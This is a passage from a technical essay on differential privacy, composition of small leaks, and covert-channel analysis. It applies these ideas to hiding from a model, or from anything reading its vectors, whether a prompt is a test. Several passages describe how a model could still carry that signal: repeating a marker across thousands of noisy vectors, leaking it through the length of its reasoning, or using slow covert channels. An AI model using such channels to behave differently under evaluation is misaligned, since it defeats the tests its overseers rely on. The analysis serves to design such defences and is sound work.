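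Maximal leakage is still an average over outputs. If a channel reveals the secret once in 10,000 uses and stays blank otherwise, L is only 0.00014 bits, but in that one case the reader is certain of the secret. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version that applies to each output. Bounding this version for every possible distribution of the data is equivalent to local differential privacy, in which any two inputs count as neighbours and δ is 0. ε then limits how far any single output can shift the reader's odds. For the faulty line, a report can triple the odds, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

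The measures give very different numbers for the same protection:

| Measure, for a fair one-bit secret | Faulty line | Vector, noise 54 | Vector, noise 2,550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guessing accuracy | 75% | 88% | 51% |
| Mutual information | 0.19 bits | 0.60 bits | 0.00045 bits |
| Min-entropy or maximal leakage | 0.58 bits | 0.82 bits | 0.029 bits |
| ε with δ = 0 | 1.1 | no finite value | no finite value |
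| ε with δ = 0.00001 | 1.1 | about 12 | about 0.16 |

Gaussian noise has no finite ε when δ is 0, because extreme outputs can be arbitrarily more likely under one input than the other. Such outputs are very rare, so a small positive δ is enough to make ε finite.

Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, connect the two families of measures. They consider the information that an output Y gives about one database entry, Xᵢ, to someone who already knows all the others, and they take the worst case over every distribution of the data:

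sup I(Xᵢ; Y | all other entries)

This quantity resembles Shannon's capacity, but it applies to one entry instead of the whole input. If a procedure is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the quantity is at most ε nats, and at most ε² nats when ε is below 1. Conversely, a cap of c nats keeps the total variation distance between the output distributions of neighbouring inputs below √(2c). Cuff and Yu also give the tightest possible version of this bound, which guarantees nothing once c reaches ln 2 nats (1 bit).

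### One record or the whole input

Differential privacy works well for large databases because one record has little effect on a total. Suppose the 4,096-number vector were an average over 10,000 people, each of whom contributed a vector of length at most 64. Replacing one person could move the average by at most 0.0128. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.26 would limit the accuracy of guesses about that person to 51 percent, while the vector could still carry up to about 8,000 bits about everyone else.

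The secret "this is a test" may affect far more of the signal than one record among thousands would. A test may differ from real use in its task, wording, length and style, and any of these differences could lead the model to produce an entirely different vector. Unless the developers can prove a smaller bound, the sensitivity is the full width of the signal, 128. Noise strong enough to hide the secret then hides everything else in the signal too. Cuff and Yu describe a definition known as free-lunch privacy, under which any two databases must produce similar outputs, and note that it limits the total information in the output to ε nats. A developer who wants every test to look like every real request wants nearly the same guarantee.

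A narrower definition of neighbours requires less noise but gives a weaker promise. *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics* (2024) argues that a privacy guarantee should state which data are possible and which inputs count as neighbours. Suppose the developers treat two prompts as neighbours if they differ in one token, and add enough noise to make μ = 0.05. Dong and colleagues prove that the guarantee for inputs that differ in k records is kμ. If 50 tokens together give away the test, kμ is 2.5, and a reader could guess correctly up to 89 percent of the time.

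Correlation between records causes the same problem in ordinary databases. Cuff and Yu give the example of a database in which every entry is the same bit. Noise that conceals one person's contribution to the average is negligible compared with the average, so anyone who reads the average learns everyone's bit. The noise still satisfies the definition, because someone who already knew the other entries would learn nothing new.

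### Protecting a chosen secret under stated assumptions

Pufferfish privacy lets the designer name the secret directly. The designer lists the pairs of facts that a reader must not be able to tell apart, and a set of distributions that the data might follow. For each pair and each distribution, the probability of any output given one fact can be at most e^ε times its probability given the other. *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022) recasts this guarantee as a limit on the mutual information between the output and the secret, given whatever is public, and derives how much Gaussian noise that limit requires.

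The assumptions can greatly reduce the noise needed. Suppose the developers could match every test with an equally likely real request whose vector lies within a distance of 1. Noise of standard deviation 20 would then limit accuracy to 51 percent, because μ would be at most 1/20. The limit on the information the vector carries about everything else would rise from 0.00045 bits to about 7 bits, which is still very little but some 16,000 times more.

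In exchange, the designer loses protection whenever the assumptions fail. A new kind of test might have no close match among real requests. Further training might also push the matched vectors apart, and the mechanism would not prevent this, because vectors clipped to length 64 can still be up to 128 apart.

PAC Privacy replaces the assumed distance with a measurement. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) introduced the approach partly because calculating sensitivity exactly is in general computationally intractable. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The paper defines privacy through a game in which someone draws data from a known distribution, processes it and shows an adversary the output. The procedure is private if no adversary, even with unlimited computing power, can recover a chosen feature of the data with more than a chosen probability.

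To set the noise, the designer runs the procedure on many samples and measures how its output varies. Let λᵢ be the variance of the output along its i-th independent direction. Noise with variance

σᵢ² = √λᵢ · (√λ₁ + … + √λ_d) / (2B)

in each direction keeps the mutual information between the data and the noisy output below B nats. This follows from the determinant formula for uneven signals. Each direction contributes at most λᵢ/(2σᵢ²) nats, and with this choice of noise the contributions add up to B.

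The designer can therefore concentrate the noise where the secret has an effect. Suppose changing real use to a test moves the vector by a distance of 1 along one direction when the rest of the prompt stays the same. If the two cases are equally likely, the variance in that direction is 0.25. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 25 in that direction, and none in the other 4,095, would limit the accuracy of guessing the secret to 51 percent and leave nearly all of the vector's other content intact.

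Like any noise fitted to measured directions, this noise fails if the model later marks tests along a different direction. The guarantee holds only for the sampled distribution. Like any cap on mutual information, it can still allow a rare input to be identified. Because the bound relies on measurement, Xiao and Devadas's result holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and the number of samples it needs grows with the number of dimensions.

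PAC Privacy suits systems whose outputs rarely depend on the secret. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, applied it to text from GPT-2. They made 128 overlapping subsets of a private text collection, with every record in exactly half of them, and trained a small add-on to the model on each subset. The secret is which subset is the real one. At each step, all 128 versions vote for a next token. If they agree, the token reveals nothing about the secret and needs no noise. If they disagree, the system adds noise to the vote of the version trained on the real subset, in proportion to the disagreement.

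This kept 74 percent of the improvement from the private text. Across a million tokens, an attacker guessing whether a given record was in the real subset could be right at most 51.08 percent of the time.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also forced some versions to memorise a marker string. At one noise level, attackers could not tell which subset was real or detect whether the real version had memorised the string. The system still produced the string at that level, about equally often whether or not the real version had memorised it.

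## How do small leaks add up over many steps?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens to answer one question and pass on a new noisy vector with each token. Noise that hides a secret in one vector can fail to hide it in all of them together, because a reader can average the noise away. Composition theorems bound the total leakage. They are needed when each step reads the original prompt, because each step then gets a new copy of the secret and the strong data-processing inequality no longer helps.

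### From adding ε to adding squares

The oldest rule, from the first papers on differential privacy in 2006, is to add the privacy parameters of each step. If each of n steps is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the n steps together are (nε, nδ)-differentially private.

Suppose a system sends 10,000 reports of a one-bit secret, each right 50.25 percent of the time. Each report has an ε of 0.01 and a δ of 0, so the total ε is 100. The total is this large because it has to cover the case where all 10,000 reports agree, which almost never happens but is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely under one value of the secret as under the other. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, point out that no smaller total is valid unless δ is allowed to rise above 0.

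In 2010 Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved that a small increase in δ buys a much lower ε. Their advanced composition theorem gives

ε_total = ε · √(2n ln(1/δ′)) + nε(e^ε − 1)

with a total δ of nδ + δ′, where the designer chooses δ′. The formula follows the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more likely an output is under one value of the secret than under the other. Each report moves the running total up or down by at most ε. The moves mostly cancel, as in a random walk, so the total typically strays from its average by about ε√n. The second term covers a slow drift towards the truth. With δ′ = 0.00001, the 10,000 reports have a total ε of 5.8.

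Kairouz and colleagues found the exact answer for steps that share the same ε and δ. They proved that the worst possible step is essentially a faulty report like the one above, because a system could imitate any other (ε, δ)-private step by processing such a report further. It is then enough to count how many reports are true. When the individual steps have δ = 0,

δ_total = Σ_j C(n, j) · max(e^(jε) − e^(ε_total) · e^((n−j)ε), 0) / (1 + e^ε)ⁿ

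where j is the number of true reports and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which ones they are. The total ε falls to about 4.4.

If the steps have different values of ε, the sum has to run over every subset of steps instead of every count. In *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, Murtagh and Vadhan (2015) proved that this exact calculation is #P-complete, or as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logic puzzle. They also gave an algorithm that approximates the answer as closely as desired in a reasonable time. In their tests with equal steps, the exact formula gave a total ε 30 to 40 percent lower than the 2010 theorem did.

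Rényi differential privacy avoids the hard sum by tracking averages of the likelihood ratio. For two output distributions P and Q and an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α] / (α − 1)

where E_Q is an average over outputs drawn from Q. Higher orders give more weight to rare, revealing outputs. At any fixed order, the divergences of successive steps simply add. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a version from 2016, requires D_α to be at most ρα at every order, which leaves a single number, ρ, to add up. A total of ρ guarantees an ε of ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). Each report costs 0.00005, so the total ρ is 0.5.

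| Rule | Total ε for 10,000 reports, at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|
| Simple addition | 100 |
| Advanced composition | 5.8 |
| Zero-concentrated privacy | 5.3 |
| Exact composition | 4.4 |

As with a single vector, ε overstates the leak. An ε of 4.4 limits a reader's accuracy only to 98.8 percent, but the reader's best strategy, a majority vote of the reports, is right 69 percent of the time.

### Ten thousand noisy vectors

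Gaussian noise has the simplest composition rule. Place n noisy vectors end to end to make one long vector. If a change in the secret can move the vectors by distances Δ₁ to Δₙ, it can move the long vector by at most √(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²), by Pythagoras' theorem. Dividing by the noise level gives

μ_total = √(μ₁² + … + μₙ²)

which is μ√n when all the steps are alike.

In the 4,096-number example, noise with a standard deviation of 6,400 gives each vector a μ of 0.02. A reader who sees one vector can guess the secret with 50.4 percent accuracy. Over 10,000 tokens, μ grows to 2 and the accuracy rises to 84 percent. A model could reach that accuracy by repeating the same marker in every vector, which is called repetition coding.

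| Noise per vector | μ per vector | Accuracy after 1 token | After 100 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,550 | 0.05 | 51% | 60% | 99.4% |
| 6,400 | 0.02 | 50.4% | 54% | 84% |
| 255,000 | 0.0005 | 50.01% | 50.1% | 51% |

Limiting the accuracy of guesses from the whole text to 51 percent requires a μ of about 0.0005 per token, which takes 100 times as much noise as a single vector needs for the same limit. By Shannon's formula, all 10,000 vectors together can then carry at most 0.00045 bits about anything, the same as a single vector with noise of 2,550. Writing more therefore doesn't raise the limit on useful content if the limit on guessing stays fixed.

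The limit also depends on the accounting method. In *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026) derived the smallest μ that a given ρ guarantees when nothing else is known about the noise. It lies between √(πρ) and √(8ρ). A Gaussian step has ρ = μ²/2, so converting to ρ and back can at worst double μ. They also proved that converting each step to μ before combining the steps gives a tighter limit than converting the total. In the example with a μ of 0.02 per token, ρ is 0.0002 per token and 2 in total. Converting the total limits accuracy to 91.7 percent, while converting each token first limits it to 89.5 percent. Both limits are valid, but looser than the 84 percent that applies when the noise is known to be Gaussian.

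### Numerical accountants and random sampling

A single number such as μ or ρ can greatly understate the protection when the secret affects only some steps. Suppose a secret shifts a noisy number in 1 percent of steps, chosen at random, and the reader doesn't know which. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that such a step has the same μ as one where the shift always happens. If that μ is 0.02, the Gaussian rule again allows 84 percent accuracy after 10,000 steps, but the real figure is close to 50.4 percent.

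Numerical accountants recover the difference by keeping the whole distribution of the privacy loss. The losses from successive steps add, so the distribution of the total loss is the convolution of each step's distribution, as Steinke (2022) explains in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. A computer can calculate this convolution quickly with the fast Fourier transform. If each step's distribution is exact, the only error comes from rounding, so researchers call these accountants lossless.

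These accountants are mainly used for DP-SGD, the standard method of training a model with differential privacy. At each step, DP-SGD picks a random batch of examples, computes how each example would change the weights (its gradient), clips each gradient to a maximum length, and adds Gaussian noise to the total. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) found that a lossless accountant can give a worse guarantee than a Rényi accountant when every batch has the same size. A lossless accountant needs a worst case that covers every trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. No single pair of gradients is worst for all of them, so the accountant must combine two cases, and the resulting overestimate of the leakage grows with the number of steps. A Rényi accountant needs the worst case at only one order. Bok's Rényi accountant gave looser guarantees than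 the lossless one in some short runs and tighter guarantees in long runs.

Other recent work studies random allocation, in which each person's data enters a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) describes it as the leading candidate to replace independent sampling, because batch sizes vary less. Its privacy loss is harder to calculate, since whether an example is used in one step now depends on whether it is used in others. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) notes that random allocation adds likelihood ratios where ordinary composition adds their logarithms, and aims to compute the result faster.

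These refinements can improve a guarantee considerably, but μ still grows as √n if the secret affects every vector and the reader sees them all.

### Steps that depend on earlier steps

In a reasoning model, each vector depends on the noisy vectors before it, and composition theorems allow for this dependence. Kairouz and colleagues describe a game in which an adversary tries to learn one hidden bit over n rounds. In each round, the adversary uses everything it has seen so far to choose a new pair of databases and a new private procedure, then receives a noisy output. The exact composition theorem holds for every strategy the adversary could use. The Gaussian rule also holds when each choice can depend on earlier outputs.

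The rule applies to a model only if the system clips every vector and draws independent noise at every step, regardless of what the earlier vectors were. The noise must still cover a complete cut.

The basic theorems assume that the designer fixes in advance how much each step leaks. A real system might use less noise for a difficult step, or let the model decide how long to reason. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers et al., 2016) introduced two tools for such cases. A privacy filter starts with a budget for total leakage and stops the process before a step would exceed it. A privacy odometer has no budget and reports how much the process has leaked so far.

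For Gaussian noise the filter is simple. It permits another step as long as

μ₁² + … + μₜ² ≤ μ_budget²

and the whole interaction then satisfies the budget, with no extra charge for adaptivity. With a budget of 2, the system could release 10,000 vectors at a μ of 0.02. A step with a tenth of the noise would use as much of the budget as 100 ordinary steps.

An odometer has to give a slightly looser bound, because the bound must hold whenever someone stops to read it, even if they chose that moment because the latest outputs were unusually revealing. Rogers and colleagues proved that this looseness is unavoidable. Filters can do better, and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) gives filters that essentially match advanced composition.

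Adding up the exact loss distributions from a lossless accountant and stopping when they exceed the budget does not, in general, give a valid filter. Regehr and colleagues proved this in 2026, as did Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) independently in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*. Suppose the process can continue with a step that leaks a little every time or with one that rarely leaks but leaks a lot when it does. The filter may find that either continuation fits the budget. But if the process picks whichever is more revealing given the first output, the combined leakage can exceed what either continuation would produce if it were chosen regardless of that output. This cannot happen with pure Gaussian steps, because a larger μ is worse in every respect.

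Regehr and colleagues also showed that, for steps that treat the two values of the secret symmetrically, the failure worsens the guarantee only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. They proposed a valid filter that updates a remaining Gaussian budget after each step. In the example of the faulty reports, with a budget of μ = 1, the older Gaussian filter would permit about 6,400 reports, and theirs would permit about 10,000 on average.

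Tran and colleagues derived an approximate filter from a central limit theorem, under which the sum of many small losses is nearly Gaussian. At realistic sampling rates the approximation underestimates the leakage, so it can't serve as a proof there.

The decision to stop can also leak information. If a filter's decisions depend only on noisy outputs, they reveal nothing beyond what those outputs already reveal. But if a model can see the prompt directly and stops early whenever it detects a test, the length of its reasoning reveals whether it detected one, and adding noise to the vectors can't prevent this.

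### Noise when writing or when reading

Suppose a model saves a vector to memory and reads it many times. If the system adds noise once, when it writes the vector, every later reading only reuses the same noisy copy. With noise of 2,550, a reader can guess the secret with 51 percent accuracy after one reading and no better after a million.

If the memory instead holds the exact vector and the system adds fresh noise at each reading, the reader can average the results. Averaging 100 readings reduces the effective noise from 2,550 to 255, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 25.5. Accuracy rises to 60 percent and then to 99.4 percent, the same accuracies as for separate tokens.

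The cache works the same way. If noise is added to the keys and values as they enter the cache, later tokens can read them without leaking anything more, whereas with fresh noise at each read, the leaks would add up. Writing to the cache still leaks an amount that depends on how many entries the secret affects. If 1,000 prompt tokens each leave one vector with noise of 2,550, and the secret affects all of them, the accuracy is already 79 percent. Rewriting a memory from the original prompt also counts as a new release, even if the new version replaces the old one.

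Adding noise when the memory is read lets the system fit the noise to the question. A small summary of the memory may have a much lower sensitivity than the whole vector, so a few narrow readings can leak less than one noisy copy of everything.

*From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of systems that retrieve private documents to answer questions, observes that research has moved from protecting one answer to protecting a continuing service, but that the way privacy budgets are reported has not kept up. It argues that a value of ε means little unless it is reported with the item protected, the period covered and the point at which information counts as released.

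### When old leaks fade

Leakage can stay bounded over many steps if the reader sees only the final state of a process. Suppose a memory keeps 90 percent of its contents at each step and adds a new vector of length at most 64, plus noise with a standard deviation of 6,400. Old messages fade while new noise keeps arriving. If the new vectors don't depend on the memory, μ for the latest version never exceeds 0.087, which limits the reader's accuracy to 51.7 percent after any number of steps. Without fading, the latest version after 10,000 steps would allow 84 percent accuracy, the same as if the reader had seen every noisy vector.

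Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, proved a general result of this kind for noisy gradient descent, in which training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce an error measure called the loss. They assumed a smooth, convex loss, meaning that its surface is shaped like a single bowl. With a suitable step size, an update then never moves two sets of weights further apart. Suppose two training runs differ only in one record, which puts them a distance Δ apart, and then both take k more noisy steps. The noise added at each of the k + 1 steps can hide a share Δ/(k + 1) of the difference. Privacy cost depends on the square of the distance, so the total cost is

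(k + 1) · (Δ/(k + 1))² / 2σ² = Δ² / (2(k + 1)σ²)

An observer who sees only the result k steps later learns 1/(k + 1) of what an observer of the first step would learn. So in a single pass over n records, the first record loses 1/n as much privacy as the last. In terms of μ, a difference that would let an observer guess with 69 percent accuracy when it arises allows only 52 percent after 99 more steps.

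The result covers a record used once. For records that training uses repeatedly, later work shows that the privacy loss levels off under further conditions. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that more iterations eventually stop adding to the privacy loss if the loss function is convex and the weights are confined to a bounded region. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, proved a converging bound for training in small batches, but their analysis requires the loss function to be smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) compares the two lines of work and notes that the bound in the strongly convex analysis approaches its plateau exponentially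 fast.

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so an update can push two nearly identical sets of weights in different directions and enlarge a difference that noise had almost hidden. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a loss function for which the final weights leak as much as all the intermediate weights together, so no guarantee that leakage fades can hold for all non-convex training. This is a worst case, and ordinary networks might leak less. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) found no benefit from hiding the intermediate weights when batches were large relative to the noise. There may be some benefit with small batches, but in its tests the leakage from an example levelled off above zero.

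A model's working memory can fail in a similar way if the model recognises an old message in the fading memory and writes it again at full strength. Developers can prevent a build-up in the latest version by clipping the whole memory to length 64 before adding noise at each step, because that version then counts as a single release with a μ of 0.02. This helps only if earlier versions leave no other trace. A reasoning model usually uses each version to write tokens and cache entries, which carry information forward, so the full √n rule applies again.

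### The cost of a private paragraph

Text can be noisy too, because a language model chooses each token at random. Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023) used this randomness to hide who wrote a document in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*. In their method, DP-Prompt, a language model paraphrases the document. At each step, the system clips the model's score for every token to a range from b₁ to b₂, divides the scores by a temperature T, turns them into probabilities and samples one token. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

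Changing the document can change the score of the chosen token by at most b₂ − b₁, which changes its probability by a factor of at most e^((b₂−b₁)/T). The scores of all the other tokens can change too, which alters the total used to scale the probabilities by at most the same factor. Each token therefore costs 2(b₂ − b₁)/T, and by simple addition n tokens cost

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T

*On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) measured scores between −95 and 8 in the model Flan-T5-large and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1.5, each token then adds 1.33 to the total ε. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) uses the same rescaling and reports the same ε per token. For a paragraph of 150 tokens, the cap that Utpala and colleagues set for open models, the total ε is 200.

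Better accounting reduces the total, but the guarantee is still too weak to be useful. Under concentrated differential privacy, each token adds at most ε²/8, or 0.22, to the privacy loss, and the paragraph's ε falls to about 73 at a δ of 0.00001. A Gaussian conversion from Chen and colleagues gives a μ of 0.83 per token and about 10 for the paragraph. At those values, a reader trying to tell two documents apart can be right at most 66 percent of the time from one token, but the limit rises above 99.9999 percent for the whole paragraph.

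The result also depends on whether the system samples from the rescaled scores or the original ones. If it samples from the rescaled scores, no token can be more than about twice as likely as any other, and with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens the text would be close to random. If it samples from the original scores, the bound on leakage is 137 per token and about 20,600 per paragraph. Limiting accuracy to 51 percent for the paragraph would require a temperature of about 31,500 on the original scores, and no token could then be more than 0.33 percent more likely than any other.

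Utpala and colleagues nevertheless measured some protection. They had ChatGPT paraphrase film reviews at a temperature of 1.5, which preserved the reviews' sentiment, and tested whether attackers could pick each review's author from ten candidates. Paraphrasing lowered the score of an attacker trained on the original reviews by 46 percent, and that of an attacker trained on paraphrases by about 25 percent. When the attacker trained on paraphrases used the full text instead of a numerical summary, the drop was only 10 percent. The tests didn't use clipping because ChatGPT didn't expose its word scores, so the protection probably came more from the rewording than from the formal guarantee.

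Common sampling settings can remove the guarantee. Many systems sample only from the 40 highest-scoring tokens to make text more readable. A token can then be possible for one document and impossible for another, so a single token may rule out a document. In one test at a temperature of 1.75, this setting raised a model's sentiment score from 0.36 to 0.64 but also raised the attacker's score from 0.05 to 0.27.

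Other methods spend the budget more carefully. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) distributes it unevenly across a text instead of giving every word the same share. *InvisibleInk* (2025) generates new text from a group of B private documents, so that one document has only a small effect on each token. With clipping threshold C and temperature τ, n tokens cost

ρ = nC² / (2B²τ²)

If C is 10, τ is 1 and the group has 100 documents, 150 tokens have a total ρ of 0.75, which limits the accuracy of a guess about any one document to 78 percent. A larger group would lower that limit. This protection depends on having many documents, but a prompt that reveals a test is usually the only document the model is working from, so the group size B is 1.

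## What did computer security learn about noise in covert channels?

Computer security researchers faced the problem of small, repeated leaks decades before differential privacy existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Even without access to files or messages, the program could encode data in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it used the disk so that another program noticed the changes in speed. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for paths that nobody intended for communication. System speed is a noisy signal, but he pointed out that suitable coding can get a message through reliably if the program has any nonzero effect on speed, however small.

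Lampson also listed the requirements for full confinement. The program must keep no memory between calls, and the customer must decide in advance everything an outsider could observe, including the bill and the running time. The operating system would then enforce those choices, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. Because this could use a lot of computing resources, he suggested bounding the capacity of the covert channels instead when the customer could accept some leakage.

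### Official limits

The US government adopted the cheaper alternative. The Department of Defense (1985) set criteria for computers that handle classified information in a standard whose cover gave it the name Orange Book. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, sorts channels by their maximum rate:

| Maximum rate | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | too high for a system to count as secure |
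| 1 to 100 bits per second | remove or reduce where practical, and be able to audit |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | acceptable in most settings, but be able to audit |
| Under 0.1 bits per second | acceptable without auditing |

The top threshold was roughly the speed of a computer terminal at the time. The guideline accepted slower leaks because many covert channels were built deeply into system designs, and narrowing them would also slow the system for legitimate users.

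Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, acknowledged that no specific policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1 bits per second, and argued that the right limit depends on the secret. A channel of 10,000 bits per second might be tolerable in a system that holds 10,000 large satellite images, because it would leak less than 0.2 percent of them in an hour. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. For a key used for eight hours, Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second. At that rate, a one-bit secret such as "this is a test" would still leak in about eight minutes.

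### Calculating the rate of a leak

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, distinguish two kinds of channel. In a storage channel, the receiver sees different responses that all take the same time. In a timing channel, the receiver always sees the same response, but its timing varies. For a storage channel, the rate is Shannon's capacity per use divided by the time per use. For a timing channel, the sender has to weigh information against time, so the capacity is

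C = max I(X; Y) / E(T)

where E(T) is the average time per symbol and the maximum is over how often the sender uses each symbol.

Suppose a response after one second means 0 and a response after two seconds means 1, with no noise. A sender who uses both equally often sends 1 bit every 1.5 seconds on average, or 0.667 bits per second. Using the one-second response 62 percent of the time sends slightly less information per response but raises the rate to 0.694 bits per second, the maximum. Counting the possible messages gives the same maximum. Every message of t seconds starts with a one-second or a two-second response, so the number of possible messages is N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). This number grows by a factor of 1.618 per second, and log₂ 1.618 is 0.694.

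Jonathan Millen extended this counting method in 1989 to channels where the time for each symbol depends on the one before. Gligor applied it to a version of Unix called Secure Xenix. The sender either filled a shared table of files or left a space in it, and the receiver found out which by trying to open a file. Depending on whether the table was already full, a symbol took 18, 18.2, 18.4 or 30 milliseconds. The growth factor x then solves

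(1 − x⁻¹⁸)(1 − x⁻¹⁸·²) = x⁻⁴⁸·⁴

which gives 0.0476 bits per millisecond, or about 48 bits per second.

This calculation leaves out noise from other users by design. Such noise can cut the rate by up to about 75 percent, but a sender can wait until the system is quiet, so Gligor advised designers not to rely on it.

Some timing channels are unavoidably random, such as a queue in which each job takes an unpredictable time to process. Venkat Anantharam and Sergio Verdú calculated the capacity of such queues in 1996. If processing times follow an exponential distribution and the server can handle an average of μ jobs per second, the timing of jobs alone can carry μ/e nats per second, or about 0.53μ bits per second. A server that can process 100 jobs per second could leak about 53 bits per second this way. They also proved that no other distribution with the same average processing time gives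 a lower capacity. Similarly, when the signal is a vector of limited power, Gaussian noise gives the lowest capacity of any additive noise with the same power.

### Defences that add randomness

Adding randomness does little harm when legitimate users don't need the signal it disturbs. Many operating systems numbered new processes in order, so a receiver could start two processes and tell from the gap between their numbers whether the sender had started one in between. Gligor put the capacity of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. Assigning the numbers at random could make that capacity negligible, with almost no effect on performance.

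Programs need to know the time, which makes timing channels harder to close. In 1991 Wei-Ming Hu described fuzzy time, a defence for a secure operating system on Digital Equipment's VAX computers. A program needs a clock to read a timing channel, so the system hides the real clock and gives each program a virtual one that ticks at random intervals. The system also adds random delays to input and output, because a program could use a disk as a substitute clock. According to Gligor, fuzzy time slowed a VAX by 5 to 6 percent. It reduces the rate of a leak, but a program can still average many imprecise readings.

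The pump, which Moskowitz and Kang developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, protects a link from a less secret system, Low, to a more secret one, High. Low needs confirmation that its messages have arrived, but High could leak information by varying when it confirms them. The pump sits between the two and stores each message from Low in a buffer, acknowledges it, and passes it on to High. When High confirms receipt, the pump deletes its copy. The pump delays its acknowledgements to Low by random amounts that depend on a moving average of High's recent response times.

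The moving average makes Low slow down when High does, which keeps the buffer from overflowing. It also weakens any signal from High. If the average covers 100 messages, a one-second delay by High on one message changes it by only 10 milliseconds, which the random delay can hide. High can still send a signal by responding slowly for a long time, so the channel remains open at a lower rate. Moskowitz and Kang report that the pump does not reduce performance when Low and High work at similar speeds.

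Noise can disrupt normal use far more. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which Low can update a record only if every user with a higher clearance agrees. One of those users can send Low a message by choosing whether to veto. To add noise, the system can make users veto at random. The table applies their formulas to a case with 13 other users. The last column assumes that nobody is sending a message and that all 15 users, including Low, veto at the given rate.

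| Chance that each user vetoes | Capacity per attempt | Average attempts per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 4.9 |
| 30% | 0.005 bits | 211 |

At the highest setting, the database is almost unusable, but the message can still get through. If an update succeeds, Low knows for certain that the sender did not veto it. If the sender never vetoes, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is over 99 percent.

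### Repeating a message through noise

Repetition also works when each observation is unreliable. Suppose a channel flips each bit with probability 0.45, so its capacity is about 0.007 bits per use. If the sender repeats one bit 1,000 times, the receiver gets an average of 550 correct copies, with a standard deviation of about 16. A majority vote fails only if about 500 or fewer copies are correct, which is more than three standard deviations below the average, so the receiver gets the bit right about 99.9 percent of the time.

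If the sender can use the channel ten times a second, the channel's capacity is 0.07 bits per second. That is below the lowest threshold in the Orange Book, but the bit still arrives in 100 seconds.

More noise makes the sender take longer. With a flip probability of 0.495, the same accuracy takes about 100,000 repetitions, or nearly three hours. The number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of the gap between the flip probability and one half, so only a flip probability of exactly one half blocks the message completely. A designer who can't achieve that must also limit how many times the sender can use the channel. At a flip probability of 0.495, keeping the receiver's accuracy below 51 percent allows only six uses.

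### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang argued that capacity is the wrong measure for a short secret, even without noise. They imagined a perfectly reliable channel on which the first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and so on. After n bits the total time is 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

C = lim n/(2ⁿ − 1) = 0

as n grows. But four bits get through without error in 15 ticks. A channel that sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity. Capacity describes the long-run rate, while a short secret may need only the first few uses.

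"Covert Channels: Here to Stay?" proposed a small message criterion to supplement capacity. The criterion specifies how long a message a designer will tolerate leaking, how long the leak takes, and how accurately the message arrives. The paper did not set official values because they depend on how sensitive the information is. Limiting a reader's accuracy to 51 percent over an entire task, as in the differential privacy examples, is a criterion of this kind.

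*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) makes a similar point about predictive mitigation, a defence that releases responses on a schedule. The defence limits the total number of bits leaked over a run, but that limit does not protect a one-bit secret.

Moskowitz and Kang believed that designers of many practical high-security systems could never eliminate covert channels completely. A technical note from DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, endorses that view, at least for designers unwilling to accept significant operational drawbacks.

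### How much can escape detection?

The Orange Book relied on auditing for channels that were impractical to close. But Gligor noted that a sender can encrypt a message before leaking it, so auditors generally cannot recover its content or distinguish it from noise.

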